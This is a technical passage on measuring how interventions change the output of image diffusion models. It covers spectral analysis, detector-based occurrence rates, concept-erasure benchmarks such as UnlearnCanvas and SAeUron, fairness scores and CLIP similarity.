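E(b) sums the power over a ring, whereas P̄(f) averages it. Outer rings contain more waves, so a summed profile falls more slowly than an averaged one. If average power falls as 1/f², summed power falls as 1/f. The curves in two papers can therefore differ noticeably for the same picture.

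To show which frequencies changed, Oh and Park take the log-ratio of the two profiles:

R(b) = log [ (E_int(b) + ε) / (E₀(b) + ε) ]

E_int is the profile with the intervention, E₀ is the profile without it, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The constant has to be small compared with the weakest band. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (Zheng and Yang, 2025) compares the logarithms of |F| + 1. The added 1 matters little where the magnitudes are large, but if a magnitude fell from 0.1 to 0.05, it would make the halving look like a drop of less than 5%.

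### Why the ratio is not enough

Suppose that a pattern consists of a coarse wave of amplitude 4 and a fine wave of amplitude 1. Power is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the powers are in the proportion 16 to 1, and the fine wave has 1/17 of the total. Several changes are possible:

| Change | Coarse power | Fine power | Fine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 | 1/17 |
| Halve the fine wave | 16 | 1/4 | 1/65 |
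| Double the coarse wave | 64 | 1 | 1/65 |
| Double both waves | 64 | 4 | 1/17 |

Halving the fine wave removes detail, while doubling the coarse wave adds contrast to the broad shapes and leaves the detail unchanged. Both changes lower the ratio from 1/17 to 1/65, so a researcher who sees only the ratio cannot tell lost detail from added contrast. The log-ratio R(b) also uses shares of the total, so it too gives identical values for the two changes. Doubling both waves changes neither measure.

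The remedy is to report the absolute power in each band as well. For each pair of images, the change is

L(f) = log₁₀ P̄_int(f) − log₁₀ P̄₀(f)

Halving the fine wave gives L = −0.6 in the fine band and 0 in the coarse band. Doubling the coarse wave gives 0 in the fine band and +0.6 in the coarse band. L is a paired difference, so the confidence intervals and prompt-level resampling described earlier apply to it directly. Averaging L over the pairs is better than averaging the raw powers first, because a few high-contrast pictures can dominate the raw average.

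Fine power may fall because the intervention blurred the picture or because it replaced a lawn with a smooth road. The way the change varies with frequency can help distinguish the two. Blurring with a Gaussian filter of width σ pixels multiplies the power at frequency f by e^(−4π²σ²f²), so a one-pixel blur leaves about 91% of the power at 0.05 cycles per pixel but only 28% at 0.18. If L is plotted against f², this kind of blur gives a straight line through the origin, and the slope gives σ. Replacing the lawn would be unlikely to produce such a line.

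Blurring the unedited images by known amounts is also a good positive control, and it lets researchers describe an effect as "equivalent to a blur of 0.7 pixels", which most readers can picture more easily than a change in log power. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) describes a similar check, which applied filters to real images and confirmed that a high-frequency score responded. That score is 1 for a typical amount of fine detail and near 0 for either a strong deficit or a strong excess, so a researcher who used it on an intervention would have to report separately whether fine detail increased or decreased.

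### Photographs as a reference

In natural photographs, power falls steeply and fairly regularly with frequency. The usual approximation is a power law:

P̄(f) ∝ f^(−β)

*Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives 2 to 3 as the typical range for the exponent β. In this range, doubling the frequency cuts the power to between a quarter and an eighth of its original value. A plot of log power against log frequency is roughly a straight line. Some papers plot amplitude instead, which halves the exponent, so an amplitude exponent of 1 is equivalent to a power exponent of 2.

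The high-frequency ratio ρ is very sensitive to β. For a 512-pixel image that follows the law exactly, with the cut-off at 0.18 cycles per pixel, ρ is about 0.19 when β is 2 and about 0.005 when β is 3. Ordinary differences between subjects can be far larger than the effect of an intervention, which is a strong reason to compare images in pairs.

The law describes the middle of the spectrum better than its upper end. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (Dzanic, Shah and Witherden, 2019) measured the spectra of face photographs at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. In the top quarter of the frequency range, amplitude at first fell roughly as f⁻⁴ (f⁻⁸ in power), then levelled off.

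Generated images differ from photographs mostly at high frequencies, but researchers disagree about whether they have more or less power there. According to *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025), the gap grows with frequency, diffusion images are usually smoother than photographs, and more denoising steps bring them closer. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites an earlier finding that diffusion images often shift towards high frequencies instead. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns, depending on the generator. A small upturn in power at the highest frequencies, where the power of real photographs keeps falling, recurred across the generators they tested.

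In one experiment, Li and colleagues passed real photographs, not generated images, through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses images and decodes them back to pixels. The reconstructions showed an upturn of 0.14 in log₁₀ power, to about 1.4 times the minimum. The upturn vanished when they removed the network's nonlinear activation functions, and fell to 0.06 when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. Their explanation is that each nonlinear layer creates new, higher frequencies and the trained filters pass these on to the output.

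In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) traced a related discrepancy to the output layer of generative adversarial networks (GANs), the family that includes StyleGAN. They changed only the last upsampling operation, which enlarges the features to full resolution. The high-frequency discrepancy disappeared in 22 of 24 experiments with two common interpolation methods, but it always remained with a method that inserts zeros between the values. FID was comparable throughout.

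Comparing steered images with photographs therefore measures the decoder's effect along with the intervention's. The unmodified generator's image from the same noise is a better reference because it passes through the same decoder. Most of the decoder's effect should then cancel, though it may not cancel exactly because the decoder is nonlinear. Photographs are still useful for judging whether a change makes the images more realistic.

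### FreeU: less high-frequency power, better votes

*FreeU* (Si, Huang and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early study that used spectra to examine an intervention on a diffusion model. Each decoder stage of the model's U-Net joins features from the network's backbone to features from a skip connection. The researchers multiplied the backbone features by a factor b and the skip features by a factor s, then looked at the Fourier amplitudes of the resulting images. Raising b lowered the high-frequency amplitudes, while changing s made little visible difference to quality.

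Si and colleagues interpreted the loss of high frequencies as better noise removal, but boosting all the backbone channels also made textures too smooth. The final method therefore boosts only half of the channels, most strongly where the average feature value is high. It also uses s to weaken only the low frequencies of the skip features. Even with these changes, the spectra showed less high-frequency content with FreeU than without it at every denoising step.

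The FreeU paper reports a study in which 35 people compared pairs of Stable Diffusion images generated from the same seed, with and without FreeU, shown in random order. FreeU received 85.34% of the votes for image quality and 85.88% for match with the prompt. Viewers clearly preferred the images with less high-frequency power. More high-frequency power does not necessarily mean a better image, because unwanted noise and fine detail such as fur both add to it, and removing either lowers the same part of the spectrum.

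The published curves also leave the size and source of the change unclear. They show relative log amplitudes, which are usually measured against the lowest frequencies. If that is the baseline here, stronger coarse structure would lower the curve just as weaker detail would, as in the two-wave example. Coarse structure could plausibly get stronger here, because the method amplifies the backbone, which carries much of the picture's structure. Absolute power in each frequency band would have shown which of the two changed and by how much.

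### Attention Frequency Modulation: which signal has the frequency?

Oh and Park's method, published in March 2026, applies the Fourier transform inside the model. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, a cross-attention layer computes a map of scores for how strongly each region of the image should use that token. The method transforms each map, multiplies its low frequencies by 1 + λ(1 − u) and its high frequencies by 1 + λu, and transforms it back. The variable u rises from 0 at the start of denoising to 1 at the end. With λ = 0.2, the method boosts the coarse part of each map by 20% at the start and the fine part by 20% at the end.

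"Measuring the Effects of Interventions on Image Generation Models" tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps. It used 50 captions from one dataset and 100 from another, with the same four seeds for each caption, which gave 200 and 400 pairs of images.

Oh and Park calculate their high-frequency ratio, ρ, from maps of how concentrated the attention is. At each location, the layer converts the attention scores into shares that add up to 1, and the map records the average of the eight largest shares. In the encoder, where they intervened, ρ fell over the last ten steps by 0.040 to 0.063 on average, depending on the cut-off and the number of pairs, and it fell in 98–99% of pairs. In the decoder, which they did not alter directly, it fell in only 56–64% of pairs.

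The late ratio went down even though the intervention boosts high frequencies late in denoising. The boost applies to the scores, and the conversion from scores to shares is nonlinear, so more fine structure in the scores can produce less of it in the map of concentration. Oh and Park say that this ratio does not measure the frequency content of the images.

Each image was split into a blurred copy and the fine residue that the blur removed. The edited and unedited versions of each part were then compared using LPIPS, a distance between two pictures fitted to human judgements of similarity. In 78% of the 200 pairs, the fine residue changed more than the blurred copy. With the edit strength λ set to zero, the distance was exactly 0, so the set-up passed the zero-strength check.

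This is decent evidence that the intervention affects fine detail more than layout. But an image that gained sharp texture and one that lost it can be equally far from the original, so these distances don't show whether the pictures became sharper or blurrier. Computing L(f) on the same 200 pairs would show which, with almost no extra computation.

### Correction Training: a deficit that becomes an excess

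The clearest recent use of image spectra is in *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (Ahn, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). At each denoising step, a diffusion model can estimate the finished picture. Ahn and colleagues train another network, the corrector, to improve that estimate, and apply it K times before the next step. K is therefore a natural measure of the intervention's strength.

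They generated 100 images at 256 by 256 pixels for every K from 0 to 10 and plotted log₁₀(P/P_real), the log ratio of the images' average power to that of real images, over frequencies from 0.1 to 0.5. With no correction, the samples had less power than real images, particularly at high frequencies. This gap shrank as K rose, and at K = 6 the spectrum roughly matched that of real images. Above K = 6, power could exceed that of real images at both low and high frequencies.

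Plotting absolute power made the overshoot visible. If power at low and high frequencies rises together, as when both waves double in the earlier example, the high-frequency ratio can stay close to its correct value while the whole picture has too much contrast.

Adding corrections also reduces the number of denoising steps, because Ahn and colleagues kept the total at about 250 network runs per image and every correction uses one. The model can take 250 denoising steps without corrections, but only about 35 with six corrections per step. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* associates more steps with spectra closer to those of real images, so the loss of steps probably worked against the corrector. The corrector's own effect may therefore be larger than the curves suggest.

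One hundred images per setting is enough to reveal a large trend, but the description of the plot includes no mention of error bars, so K = 6 is a rough estimate of the crossing point. The average can also match the reference while some images are too smooth and others too sharp. A matching spectrum also doesn't identify the best setting by other measures. Ahn and colleagues used 2, 2, 5 and 9 corrections in their main comparisons on four base models, and two corrections lowered one model's FID from 9.58 to 2.07.

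### What a spectrum leaves out

The power spectrum discards phase, which determines where the waves line up to form edges and objects. Replacing the phases in a portrait with random ones, while keeping the power of every wave, produces an image with the same spectrum and no visible face. Mirroring an image also leaves the radial profile unchanged, and moving a hat from a man's head to the pavement may hardly affect it. The spectrum is also an unreliable way to detect a change of subject, such as the earlier swap of a dog for an equally furry cat.

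Anatomical errors can go undetected in the same way. Galinska and colleagues changed a model's training and the spacing of its denoising steps to favour the frequencies that people see best. Viewers preferred the new images to the original model's in 65% of comparisons, but these comparisons included only pairs in which reviewers had found no missing legs, merged objects or similar faults in either image. The new model's images passed that review 54% of the time and the original's 55%, so the change made the images look more realistic without reducing the number of gross errors.

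Ahn and colleagues show a related failure in which, in some selected examples, repeated correction made irregular textures unnaturally tidy, such as strawberry seeds in a regular grid. A grid produces sharp peaks at a few points in the two-dimensional spectrum, but averaging over rings mixes these peaks with weaker waves in the same ring. Looking at the full two-dimensional spectrum is therefore useful when an intervention might create repeating patterns. A spectrum computed from brightness can also miss colour changes, because a red dress and a blue one may be equally bright.

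Conversely, a spectrum can register changes that nobody would see. Galinska and colleagues apply a standard formula for human contrast sensitivity to a viewer 50 centimetres from a typical laptop screen. Under those assumptions, the finest stripes, two pixels from crest to crest, need roughly 40 times as much contrast to be visible as stripes about 15 pixels apart. A large percentage change in the few highest-frequency rings of the spectrum may therefore be invisible, so it makes sense to report several bands and not base a claim about blur on the highest one.

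### File formats, sizes and crops

JPEG compression discards fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss but that a spectral measure is meant to detect. Dzanic and colleagues fitted a decay curve to the top quarter of each spectrum and used its two parameters to separate photographs from the output of five generators. Accuracy fell from 99.2% on uncompressed images to 94.4% at JPEG quality 95 (a common default) and 83.9% at quality 85, where the spectra of three of the generators were almost indistinguishable from those of photographs. Li and colleagues found that stronger compression lowered the power in the tail, though the upturn survived at quality 60. If a script saves the unedited images losslessly and the edited ones as JPEGs, the intervention will appear to have blurred the images.

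Resizing an image shifts its whole spectrum. Halving the width and height moves a wave at 0.1 cycles per pixel to 0.2, past Oh and Park's cut-off, and makes waves that were above 0.25 too fine for the smaller image to represent. Dzanic and colleagues' accuracy dropped to 88.8% on uncompressed images of 256 by 256 pixels, but most of those showed cats or other animals instead of faces, so resolution was not the only difference.

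Cropping matters less on average. Cropping the 1,024-pixel images to 768 pixels barely changed their mean spectra. But cropping a single portrait can remove a blurred background and keep the sharp face, which considerably changes the balance between frequency bands. It is safest to compare uncropped images at the generator's own resolution, saved in a lossless format.

Researchers can skip the decoder and measure the compressed representation directly, but a change there is not yet a measurement of visible detail. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* reports that these representations also follow a falling power law, though Galinska and colleagues leave to future work how image frequencies translate into the compressed space.

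### When to measure the spectrum first

Spectra are the right first measurement when an intervention is expected to change sharpness, texture or noise. Such interventions include rescaling skip connections, replacing an upsampling layer, altering the last denoising steps, adding a corrector and ablating the U-Net's shallow blocks. The shallow blocks work at higher resolution, and Zheng and Yang found that high-frequency components often change most there, especially late in denoising.

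Spectral measurements also take little compute, so they are a practical way to check for damage during a sweep of steering strengths. Suppose a direction is meant to add hats. A hat changes a small part of the picture, so L(f) should stay near zero for most pairs at moderate strengths. If power above 0.18 cycles per pixel suddenly halves at one strength, the images at that strength have probably begun to blur, and if it rises several-fold, they may be breaking up into noise. The researcher can then look at those images first. Checking whether the images contain hats still requires a detector.

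## Counting content with classifiers and detectors

To find out whether an intervention adds hats, a researcher can run a recognition model on every generated image. A classifier gives the whole image a probability for each of its classes, a detector draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. An image counts as containing a hat if the model's confidence reaches a chosen threshold, and the occurrence rate is the share of images that reach it.

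### GAN Dissection

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made early and influential use of this method on a generator's internals. They studied GANs that were each trained on pictures of one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. The layer they examined most has 512 units, and each unit computes a coarse map with one value for every location in the picture. A segmentation network with labels for 336 kinds of object assigned a class to each pixel of the finished images.

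They first looked for units whose maps matched a class. For each unit, they enlarged the map to the size of the image, kept the region above a threshold, and divided the area that region shared with the class by the total area the two covered. One unit in a dining-room model scored 0.34 for tables, and it matched tables of different colours, shapes and materials.

A unit can be active wherever there is a tree without helping to draw the tree, so they also intervened. They forced a set of units off, by setting them to zero, or on, by setting them to a constant chosen for the class, and compared the results:

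δ = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

Here s_c is 1 where the segmentation network finds class c and 0 elsewhere, and E averages over random inputs and locations. Bau and colleagues call δ the average causal effect. To compare rare classes with common ones, they divide s_c by its average value in ordinary images.

Suppose trees cover 10% of the area in ordinary images, 30% with the units on and 2% with them off. The difference between on and off is 0.28, or 2.8 after dividing by the 10% in ordinary images. Both images in this comparison are modified, so δ combines what the units can add with what disappears without them. The two paired differences from the ordinary image, +20 points with the units on and −8 points with them off, measure these effects separately and are usually more informative.

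Objects tend to depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues searched for the set with the largest effect. In conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units removed most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues hypothesize that the GAN has learned that a bedroom must have a window and a conference room must have chairs, which seems plausible.

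The result for tables also illustrates that a pixel score doesn't separate changes in the size of objects from changes in their number. The number of table pixels falls by the same amount whether every table shrinks to half its area or half of the tables disappear. The share of images that contain a table might stay near 100% in the first case and fall substantially in the second.

### What each kind of model can register

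| Model | Output | Presence | Number | Area | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image classifier | A probability for each class | Yes | No | No | No |
| Object detector | A box, label and confidence for each object | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Segmentation by class | A class for each pixel | Yes | Not if objects touch | Yes | Yes |
| Segmentation by object | A separate mask for each object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

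A whole-image classifier gives the least information about objects, but it is the natural choice for a property of the whole picture, such as artistic style, that has no specific location. However, a classifier can respond to the wrong evidence. One that learned hats from photographs of cowboys may give a high hat probability to a bareheaded man on a horse. A detector draws a box around what it detects, so a researcher can check whether the box is on a hat.

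*A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) lists several scores that compare an image's content with its prompt. Among them, SOA measures whether the named objects are present, VISOR measures whether they are arranged as the prompt describes, and a counting score measures whether their number matches the prompt.

Segmentation can also mark the region where an intervention should change the image. Xu and colleagues used SAM 3, a segmentation model, to outline the target object in the unsteered image. They kept that outline fixed for every steering strength and method, so all the scores referred to the same part of the image.

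These models can only count things they have labels for. One unit in *GAN Dissection* responded consistently to white bars along the top and bottom of the picture, but the segmentation network had no label for them. It had no label for visual glitches either, so Bau and colleagues picked out 20 glitch-causing units by eye, which took about ten minutes. Switching those units off lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave 43.17.

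Labels that are close in meaning cause a different problem. The network sometimes used "ottoman" where people used "sofa". An intervention that makes sofas slightly lower could therefore reduce the sofa count without removing any furniture. Counting the two labels together would be safer.

### How the threshold changes the rate

Consider again the experiment with 200 pairs of images, in which the rate of hats rose from 30% to 45%. Suppose that those figures came from a threshold of 0.5, and that the researcher recounts the same images at two others:

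| Threshold | Hats before | Hats after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76 (38%) | 104 (52%) | +14 points |
| 0.50 | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) | +15 points |
| 0.80 | 44 (22%) | 48 (24%) | +2 points |

The images are identical in all three rows, but the effect almost vanishes at the strictest threshold. Reporting only the middle row would hide this. Most of the additional hats have a confidence between 0.5 and 0.8. They could be half-formed hats or fully formed hats of an unusual kind, so the researcher should look at some of them before deciding what the intervention does.

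A count also treats very different changes alike. An image whose confidence rises from 0.49 to 0.51 adds one hat to the total, and so does one that rises from 0.01 to 0.99, but a rise from 0.51 to 0.99 adds nothing. Averaging the confidences avoids this, but the result is no longer a share of images, and a general shift in confidence can look like a change in content.

Errors in recognition affect the rate in a predictable way. Let q be the true share of images with a hat, a the probability that the detector finds a hat that is there, and b the probability that it reports one that isn't. The measured rate is

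r = a·q + b·(1 − q)

Raising the detector's threshold lowers both its true positive rate, a, and its false positive rate, b. If the intervention changes neither rate, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (a − b). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, a true rise of 15 percentage points is measured as about 13, which is a tolerable error.

The more serious problem is that an intervention can change a, the detector's true positive rate. Suppose 30% of images contain a hat both before and after the intervention, and the detector's false positive rate stays at 5%. If the intervention blurs the images and a falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the measured rate drops from 30.5% to 24.5%, even though no hat has disappeared. Comparing the spectra of the same image pairs would reveal the blur.

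Many classifiers have no explicit threshold and output the most probable class, which amounts to using a threshold that varies from image to image. With 50 classes, the top class may have a probability only just above 2%, and the classifier must output one of the 50 even when the image shows none of them.

### TIAM: success rates over many seeds

Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues, in *TIAM*, turned detection into a success rate for text-to-image models. Their score is

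TIAM = E[ f(G(t(z), χ), y(z)) ]

where t is a prompt template, z the words that fill it, χ the starting noise, and y(z) the list of things that should appear. The function f is 1 if the detector finds all of them and 0 otherwise. In the main experiment, the template was "a photo of" followed by two different objects from a list of 24. Both orders count, so there are 552 prompts, and each model generated 64 images for each prompt, or 35,328 in all.

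The detector was YOLOv8, which recognises 80 kinds of everyday object, with a threshold of 0.25. Raising the threshold to between 0.4 and 0.8 did not change the ranking of the models, which supports comparisons between them but is little evidence about the rates themselves. If the masks of two different objects overlap almost completely, the program discards both, presumably because the detector has labelled one animal as two different kinds. Every prompt asks for a photo because the detector was trained on photographs and may do worse on sketches. It may also do worse when an intervention changes a picture's style.

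The six systems tested succeeded in 95% to 99% of images when the prompt contained one object and in 41% to 65% when it contained two. Two of these systems use Attend-and-Excite, an intervention that alters denoising so that the cross-attention maps respond to every object in the prompt. All six systems used the same 64 seeds, so the comparison with the ordinary models is paired.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | First object present | Second object present | Both present |
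|---|---|---|---|
| Without Attend-and-Excite | 80% | 60% | 41% |
| With Attend-and-Excite | 85% | 75% | 64% |

The overall success rate rose by 23 points, and most of the gain came from the second object. Without the intervention, at least one object was present in 80 + 60 − 41 = 99% of images, so nearly every failure was missing exactly one object. With the intervention, the same calculation gives 96%, so the share of images with neither object seems to have risen from about 1% to about 4%. Rounding makes these small figures rough, but the images with neither object are worth inspecting to see whether the intervention sometimes breaks the picture.

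Grimal and colleagues also computed each seed's success rate across all 552 prompts. The differences between models were small compared with the differences between seeds of a single model. They recommend at least 32 images per prompt and report that about 300 prompts are enough for a reliable score. Anyone who wants the average effect of an intervention, rather than the rate for each prompt, can use fewer seeds and more prompts, for the reasons given earlier.

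The method can also check colour. A segmentation model outlines the object, and f is 1 only if at least 40% of the pixels inside the outline are closest to the requested colour. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right object for 95% of prompts such as "a photo of a green giraffe", but only about 45% of those objects had the right colour. The models did better with cars and refrigerators than with animals, probably because their training data contained more green cars than green giraffes.

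As a check, 57 people judged 32 of the images, and their judgements correlated with the automatic score at 0.82. That is a good result, though 32 images is a small sample.

### Removing a style or an object

Evaluating concept erasure requires at least two counts, one of how often the model still draws the erased concept and one of how often it draws other concepts correctly. A model that draws only grey squares would get a perfect score on the first count despite being useless. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark around this problem, *UnlearnCanvas*. They took photographs of 20 kinds of object and converted each photograph into 60 artistic styles, so every picture has both a style label and an object label. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained one classifier for styles and another for objects.

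The styles in *UnlearnCanvas*, a dataset built for the purpose, are much easier for a classifier to recognise than those in WikiArt, a collection of real paintings. A classifier trained on WikiArt identified the style of only 56.7% of images from a version of Stable Diffusion trained on the same collection. The equivalent figure for *UnlearnCanvas* was 98%. A test using the WikiArt classifier would therefore have counted the style as removed in over 40% of images before any intervention.

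The benchmark measures three accuracies after a method has removed a target:

- Unlearning accuracy (UA) uses prompts that name the target. It is the share of images that the classifier does not assign to the target.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) uses prompts for other concepts of the same type, such as other styles when the target is a style. It is the share that the classifier labels correctly.
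- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share labelled correctly for the other type, such as objects when the target is a style.

The results below, in per cent, are averages over many targets. ESD trains the model to steer away from the target, UCE rewrites cross-attention weights with a direct formula, and SalUn retrains selected weights so that the model draws a different concept. The last row is an SAE method from Cywiński and Deja (2025). Their paper, *SAeUron*, took its figures for the other methods from the benchmark.

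| Method | UA, styles | IRA, styles | CRA, styles | UA, objects | IRA, objects | CRA, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |

ESD and UCE have about the same UA for style removal. But after UCE removes a style, the classifier recognises fewer than half of the objects in unrelated pictures, so much of UCE's 98.4% UA may reflect general damage to the model.

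Measured retention also depends on which other concepts the test includes. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove combinations, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, while keeping dogs and Van Gogh's style individually. ESD removed the combination in 91.4% of images and kept 84.4% of unrelated content, but it kept only 4.9% of other objects in the same style and 14.7% of the same object in other styles. A test that used only unrelated prompts would have missed nearly all of this damage.

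SAeUron leaves the weights alone and changes activations during generation. Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, on activations from every denoising step. To find the features for a concept, they compute for each feature i

score(i) = share of activation on images with the concept − share of activation on images without it

where the share is the average activation of feature i divided by the total for all features. Very few features have high scores, and the method selected about two per object on average. During generation, wherever a selected feature is more active than usual, the method multiplies it by a negative number, which pushes the image away from the concept. It then passes the result on with everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

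By the three accuracies, SAeUron does better on styles and SalUn does better on objects. The set-up helped SAeUron somewhat, because its SAEs were trained on prompts that named the benchmark's own styles and objects. It was less accurate on concepts the SAE had never seen. *SAEmnesia* (2025) points out another weakness. Training without labels can spread one concept over several features, so removing it takes more computation.

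### D-Scope: ten styles, one feature each

In September 2026, Xu and colleagues measured the same three accuracies on two newer generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They trained new style classifiers because the released one failed on these models, and kept only the ten styles that the new classifiers recognised reliably. For each style, they suppressed the single feature with the highest SAeUron score in images of eight subjects with five seeds each, giving 40 images per style and 400 per model.

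They tried 15 SAEs on each model and selected the one with the highest UA among those with an average IRA and CRA of at least 90%. These configurations gave the suppression rates reported earlier, 53.8% on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% with mismatched features. The classifiers still recognised 96.4% of the other styles and 92.5% of the objects on SANA-Sprint, and 94.9% and 97.0% on Nitro.

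The averages conceal enormous differences between styles:

| Suppressed style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Pencil Drawing | 100% | 87.5% |
| Ukiyoe | 75% | 2.5% |
| Blossom Season | 70% | 10% |
| Watercolor | 67.5% | 50% |
| Comic Etch | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Pop Art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5% | 0% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90% |

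On SANA-Sprint, the method either removes a style from most images or hardly affects it, so almost none of the ten styles has a result near the 53.8% average. If the ten were a random sample of styles, the 95% interval for the average would extend roughly 30 points either way. The method removes Neon Lines and Pop Art almost completely on one model but not on the other, which suggests that the outcome depends more on the chosen feature than on how hard the style is to remove. Suppressing Pencil Drawing on Nitro also reduced the recognition of other styles to 77.8%, well below the 90% required of the average.

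Xu and colleagues include pictures that the classifier assigned to another style but that still show brushwork, mosaic structure or etched lines. A picture can count as suppressed when Van Gogh drops from the most probable style to a close second. The 53.8% is the share of images for which the classifier's top style changed, and the share in which a person would find no trace of the original style is probably lower. Also reporting the average probability of the target style would help distinguish weakening the style from removing it.

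### The balance of a set of images

Some interventions aim to change the proportions of several classes. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li et al., 2025) presents DiffLens, a method for balancing the gender, age and race of generated faces. It trains an SAE on the U-Net's bottleneck, finds the features that most affect a small classifier's prediction of an attribute such as gender, and scales those features up or down during generation. For an attribute with three or four classes, it picks one class at random for each batch and amplifies that class's features.

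To measure the result, they run FairFace, a classifier of apparent gender, age and race, on the finished images and calculate the fairness discrepancy:

FD = ‖ p̄ − E[y] ‖

Here y is the classifier's list of class probabilities for one image, E averages it over the images, p̄ is the desired distribution (usually equal shares), and ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two lists. A balanced set scores 0. With two classes, FD is √2 times the distance of either share from one half, so it is easy to convert back into proportions.

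The first model they tested, P2, generates faces without a prompt. Its gender FD fell from 0.226 to 0.002, which means the share of men rose from about 34% to almost exactly half. In Stable Diffusion, which they tested with prompts for four occupations, gender FD fell from 0.564 to 0.046, so the larger group's average share fell from about 90% to 53%. Race was harder to balance. Its FD fell from 0.718 to 0.447 in P2 and from 0.558 to 0.401 in Stable Diffusion.

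Very small FD values don't distinguish between methods. Latent Editing, a competing method, scored 0.003 for gender on P2. With 10,000 images, a perfectly balanced generator would typically score around 0.005 by chance, so a score of 0.002 is no evidence that a method is better than one scoring 0.003. Scores for different attributes are not directly comparable either, because the largest possible FD is 0.71 with two classes and 0.87 with four.

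The order of averaging also matters. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* calculates FD for each of four occupations and then averages the scores. According to the supplement, the occupations are doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist, two with mostly male faces and two with mostly female ones. If the images were pooled first, a model that made every doctor a man and every nurse a woman could appear perfectly balanced.

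Because FD uses probabilities without a threshold, a set that is half men and half women scores 0, and so does a set in which the classifier rates every face as equally likely to be a man or a woman. An intervention could therefore lower FD by making faces harder to classify. Counting the faces that pass a threshold of, say, 0.9 for each class would show whether this had happened.

The P2 evaluation is also somewhat circular, because FairFace both supplied the labels for the small classifier that DiffLens uses to choose features and scored the results. If FairFace's gender labels depend partly on hair length, DiffLens may select a short-hair feature and score well on gender balance by changing hair length. Shi and colleagues did find features for short hair and moustaches among those that affect gender. A second classifier trained on other data would be a useful check.

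### What a low rate does not establish

If a researcher removes a concept and finds it in none of 200 images, the true rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 1.5%. The rate for other kinds of prompt is more uncertain. Zhang and colleagues attacked nine removal methods with an algorithm that searches for prompts that bring the target back. UA fell below 60% for every method. UCE's UA fell from over 90% to below 50%, so more than half of the images generated under attack contained the concept UCE was meant to remove.

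Later edits can also bring a concept back. When Zhang and colleagues removed six styles one after another, the UA of the earlier styles fell as they removed more. The model must have kept some ability to draw those styles, even though the first tests barely detected it.

SAeUron's UA dropped only slightly under the same kind of attack. But SAeUron does not change the model's weights, so everything the model learned about the concept is still there, and anyone who can switch off the SAE can recover it. A low rate is evidence that the intervention blocks the concept under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the model has lost the concept.

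UA also counts an unrecognisable picture as a success. Zhang and colleagues checked which labels the classifier gave to images generated after ESD had removed an object. For most objects, the most frequent label was "Sea" or "Trees". The pictures contained no identifiable object, only textures that resembled waves and foliage, but the classifier had to assign one of its labels. It gave SalUn's images 11 different labels, and those images still had the outlines of objects. Removing "Sea" itself with ESD gave a relatively low UA, probably because the wavy textures that counted as successes for every other object counted as failures for this one.

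IRA and CRA do not detect this problem, because they use prompts that don't mention the target. A method could turn every picture of a dog into static, leave the images for all other prompts unchanged, and score 100% on all three accuracies. That might be acceptable for a safety filter, but it would be poor evidence that a certain feature represents dogs, since breaking the picture removes the dog whatever the feature represents.

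If the prompt is for a dog on a sofa in a watercolour style, the researcher can check, with little extra work, that the sofa and the style are still there after the dog has gone. Publishing the labels that the "removed" images received, and the share for which no label had a high probability, also helps. UA is the same whether a hundred dog pictures become cats, empty sofas or grey noise, although these results are evidence of three quite different interventions.

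## Scoring images against a text description

A classifier can count how many dogs disappear from a set of images, but few classifiers have a label for a weathered face, a chaotic street or a formal-looking room. For properties like these, researchers use models trained on images and text together, which can score a picture against any description. The score can depend heavily on how the researcher words the description.

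### CLIP similarity

The most widely used scorer of this kind is CLIP, the model whose embeddings the golden-retriever project steered. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training pushes the vectors of an image and its own caption towards the same direction and those of mismatched pairs apart. To score a picture, a researcher computes its vector v and the vector c of the description, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

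cos(c, v) = c · v / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

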